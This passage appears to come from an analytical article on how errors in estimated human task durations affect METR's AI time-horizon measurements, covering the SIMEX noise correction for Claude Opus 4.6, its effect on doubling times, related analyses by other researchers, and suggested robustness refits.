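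These figures correspond to standard deviations of 1.05 for an estimate and 0.78 for a single baseline, on the natural logarithmic scale. About a third of the estimates are therefore off by more than a factor of 2.9. Even if the estimates are unbiased, one estimate gives only about half as much information as one successful baseline. SiP's developers were much more accurate in estimating their own seven-hour tasks, with a standard deviation of about 0.6.

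METR's note doesn't give the number of tasks in this comparison or the typical ratio of measured to estimated time, so it shows how far the estimates scatter but not whether they are usually too low or too high. The comparison covers only tasks that somebody finished, and errors may be larger on tasks nobody finished.

### Removing the noise from the latest horizons

Nobody can remove the errors from the task lengths, so METR estimated their effect on the horizon using SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR added more random error to the lengths, refitted the curve on 200 altered datasets for each amount of added error, and tracked how the horizon changed as the error grew. It then extended that trend backwards to estimate what the horizon would be if the lengths had no error.

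For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR repeated the correction with other curves and with only the tasks it has kept private.

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6's results | Corrected 50% horizon, all tasks | Corrected 50% horizon, private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard logistic curve | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 5 h 20 min (−26%) |
| Logistic, with success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 5 h 9 min (−26%) |
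| Logistic, with one slope for all systems | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min (−3%) |
| Weibull, a curve from survival analysis | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 5 h 13 min (−30%) |

The correction barely changes the horizon when all systems share a single slope, which suggests that the noise inflates a system's horizon mostly by flattening its own curve. The single-slope curve also predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than METR's other alternatives did. After the correction, the horizons from all four curves are within about an hour of each other on the full suite.

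The correction for noise in the task lengths is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it thinks the lengths already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from none to a 150% increase. Overall, METR thinks noise may have inflated the strongest systems' 50% horizons enough that they should be about 30% shorter, though it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. It thinks 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer.

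METR's SIMEX correction also assumes that errors are unrelated to a task's true length and average zero on the logarithmic scale. If estimators instead shift their estimates for long tasks towards the middle of the range, as people did in laboratory experiments, the longest listed durations may not be overestimates, and the correction could go too far.

METR found no substantial effect on 50% horizons for systems before Opus 4.5, which is consistent with the minimal effect in the original paper. But an error that affects only the newest systems' horizons also changes the recent trend. Suppose the horizon seems to grow eightfold in a year, a doubling time of four months. If the first horizon is right but the last should be 30% shorter, the horizon actually grew 5.6-fold, and the doubling time is 4.8 months. Scatter alone, without shared bias, could therefore make progress seem to speed up.

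A simpler test capped every task length at eight hours. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10% to 15%. Some horizons remained above eight hours, so METR concluded that gross overestimates of long tasks were not the reason for the long horizons. That is reasonable, but the cap would not reveal long tasks that researchers had underestimated. As METR notes, it also would not correct the estimate for a task that takes two hours but was estimated at six.

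Errors in the estimated durations of short tasks also matter, because a strong system's failures on those tasks can lengthen its horizon. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and with no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve, the shallower slope had lengthened the horizon. If a task listed at four minutes takes half an hour, as some SWE-bench issues did, a strong system's failure on it could lengthen that system's horizon in the same way.

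### How far the doubling time moves

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler kept the listed task lengths but treated them as uncertain. The analysis accounted for the small number of baselines per task and assigned a separate uncertainty to METR's estimates for tasks without a successful human attempt. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The confidence intervals of the horizons widened by 14%. If that increase is measured on a logarithmic scale, an interval from half to twice the central figure would widen to about 0.45 to 2.2 times it.

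The intervals widen only modestly because the choice of tasks had already made them wide, and METR regards that choice as a larger source of uncertainty than anything in the analysis. The modest widening therefore doesn't mean that the estimated durations are accurate.

ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This follows almost directly from the size of the assumed error, since METR's standard deviation of 0.78 between single baselines corresponds to a factor of 2.2. The result indicates how much a systematic error of that size would matter, but it is not evidence that one exists.

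Such an error would not change the doubling time either, whatever its size. Only an error that varies with task length would. ErnestScribbler names one possible source of such an error that the analysis could not test, which is that stronger baseliners may have taken the harder tasks. The doubling time would also change if the estimates became increasingly too high or too low as tasks got longer. The 10% limit therefore holds for the variations ErnestScribbler tried, but not for every error the estimates could contain.

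The shape of the trend would be uncertain even if the human times were exact. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trend shapes to the TH1.1 data, treating the listed times as true. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar values for past horizons, but their forecasts differed greatly. The newest horizons should be the most useful for telling these shapes apart, but they also depend most on estimated durations.

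### Difficulty for AI systems as a check

Listed lengths are useful only if they track how hard the tasks are for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian found that they track difficulty well across METR's suite, although difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. They fitted a curve that could bend in that range and compared it with a version of METR's straight-line model on task families left out of the fit. The curve did better on all 12 measures, although not all the differences were statistically clear. It also substantially changed the horizons of six systems that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's confidence intervals.

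Above 30 minutes, the relationship between listed task length and difficulty is close to a straight line, and estimates gradually replace measured times over this range. If estimators had halved all lengths above eight hours, difficulty should rise abruptly among tasks listed at four hours or more, unless something else offset it. Nguyen and Fithian's curve has no such rise. This is only weak evidence against a large, sudden bias, because the suite has few long tasks and a smooth curve can hide an abrupt rise. A bias that grew steadily with length would not show up, since it would change the line's slope but leave it straight.

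Their model also gives each AI system an ability score. After rescaling with two constants, these scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 on a logarithmic scale. How the systems compare therefore depends largely on their successes and failures. The human times mainly supply the two constants. The first sets the level of the horizons in hours, and the second sets how many doublings of the horizon correspond to a given gain in ability. An error in one task's length would barely affect either constant. A bias shared by all the tasks would change the first, and a bias that grew with task length would change the second, and therefore the doubling time.

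Nguyen and Fithian list accurate measurement of human times as one condition for a meaningful horizon. They assume for their analysis that METR's data meet this condition, and do not test whether tasks with expert-estimated times behave differently from timed ones.

### Refitting the trend on measured tasks alone

The most obvious check is to drop every task whose duration was estimated and fit the trend again. Neither METR's March note nor Nguyen and Fithian's paper contains such a fit, and ErnestScribbler's summary of results doesn't mention one. Kinniment and colleagues ran robustness checks on METR's November 2026 results, but it is unclear whether these included a fit on measured tasks alone.

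This refit would be less informative for the newest systems than it sounds. The five tasks of eight hours or more that have baselines in TH1.1 are very probably the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, whose length METR assigned. If so, no length of eight hours or more in TH1.1 comes from people's completion times.

According to METR's note, Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its attempts at four of those five RE-Bench tasks, and Opus 4.5 had already succeeded every time at the fifth. If these were the only long tasks left, the fit would have almost no failures from which to locate Opus 4.6's limit, and its horizon would probably become both longer and less certain. When METR instead left out all 34 public tasks, including these five, the horizon fell by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes the fall to Opus 4.6's high RE-Bench scores.

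Refitting without the estimated durations would work better for systems with horizons of an hour or less, because their horizons depend mainly on shorter tasks, most of which were timed. That could show whether the trend up to 2024 still holds. For later systems, METR could instead publish horizons and doubling times calculated twice, once with all the estimated durations halved and once with them doubled, keeping the measured ones unchanged. This would test the effect of an error that all the estimates share, which adding random noise would not.
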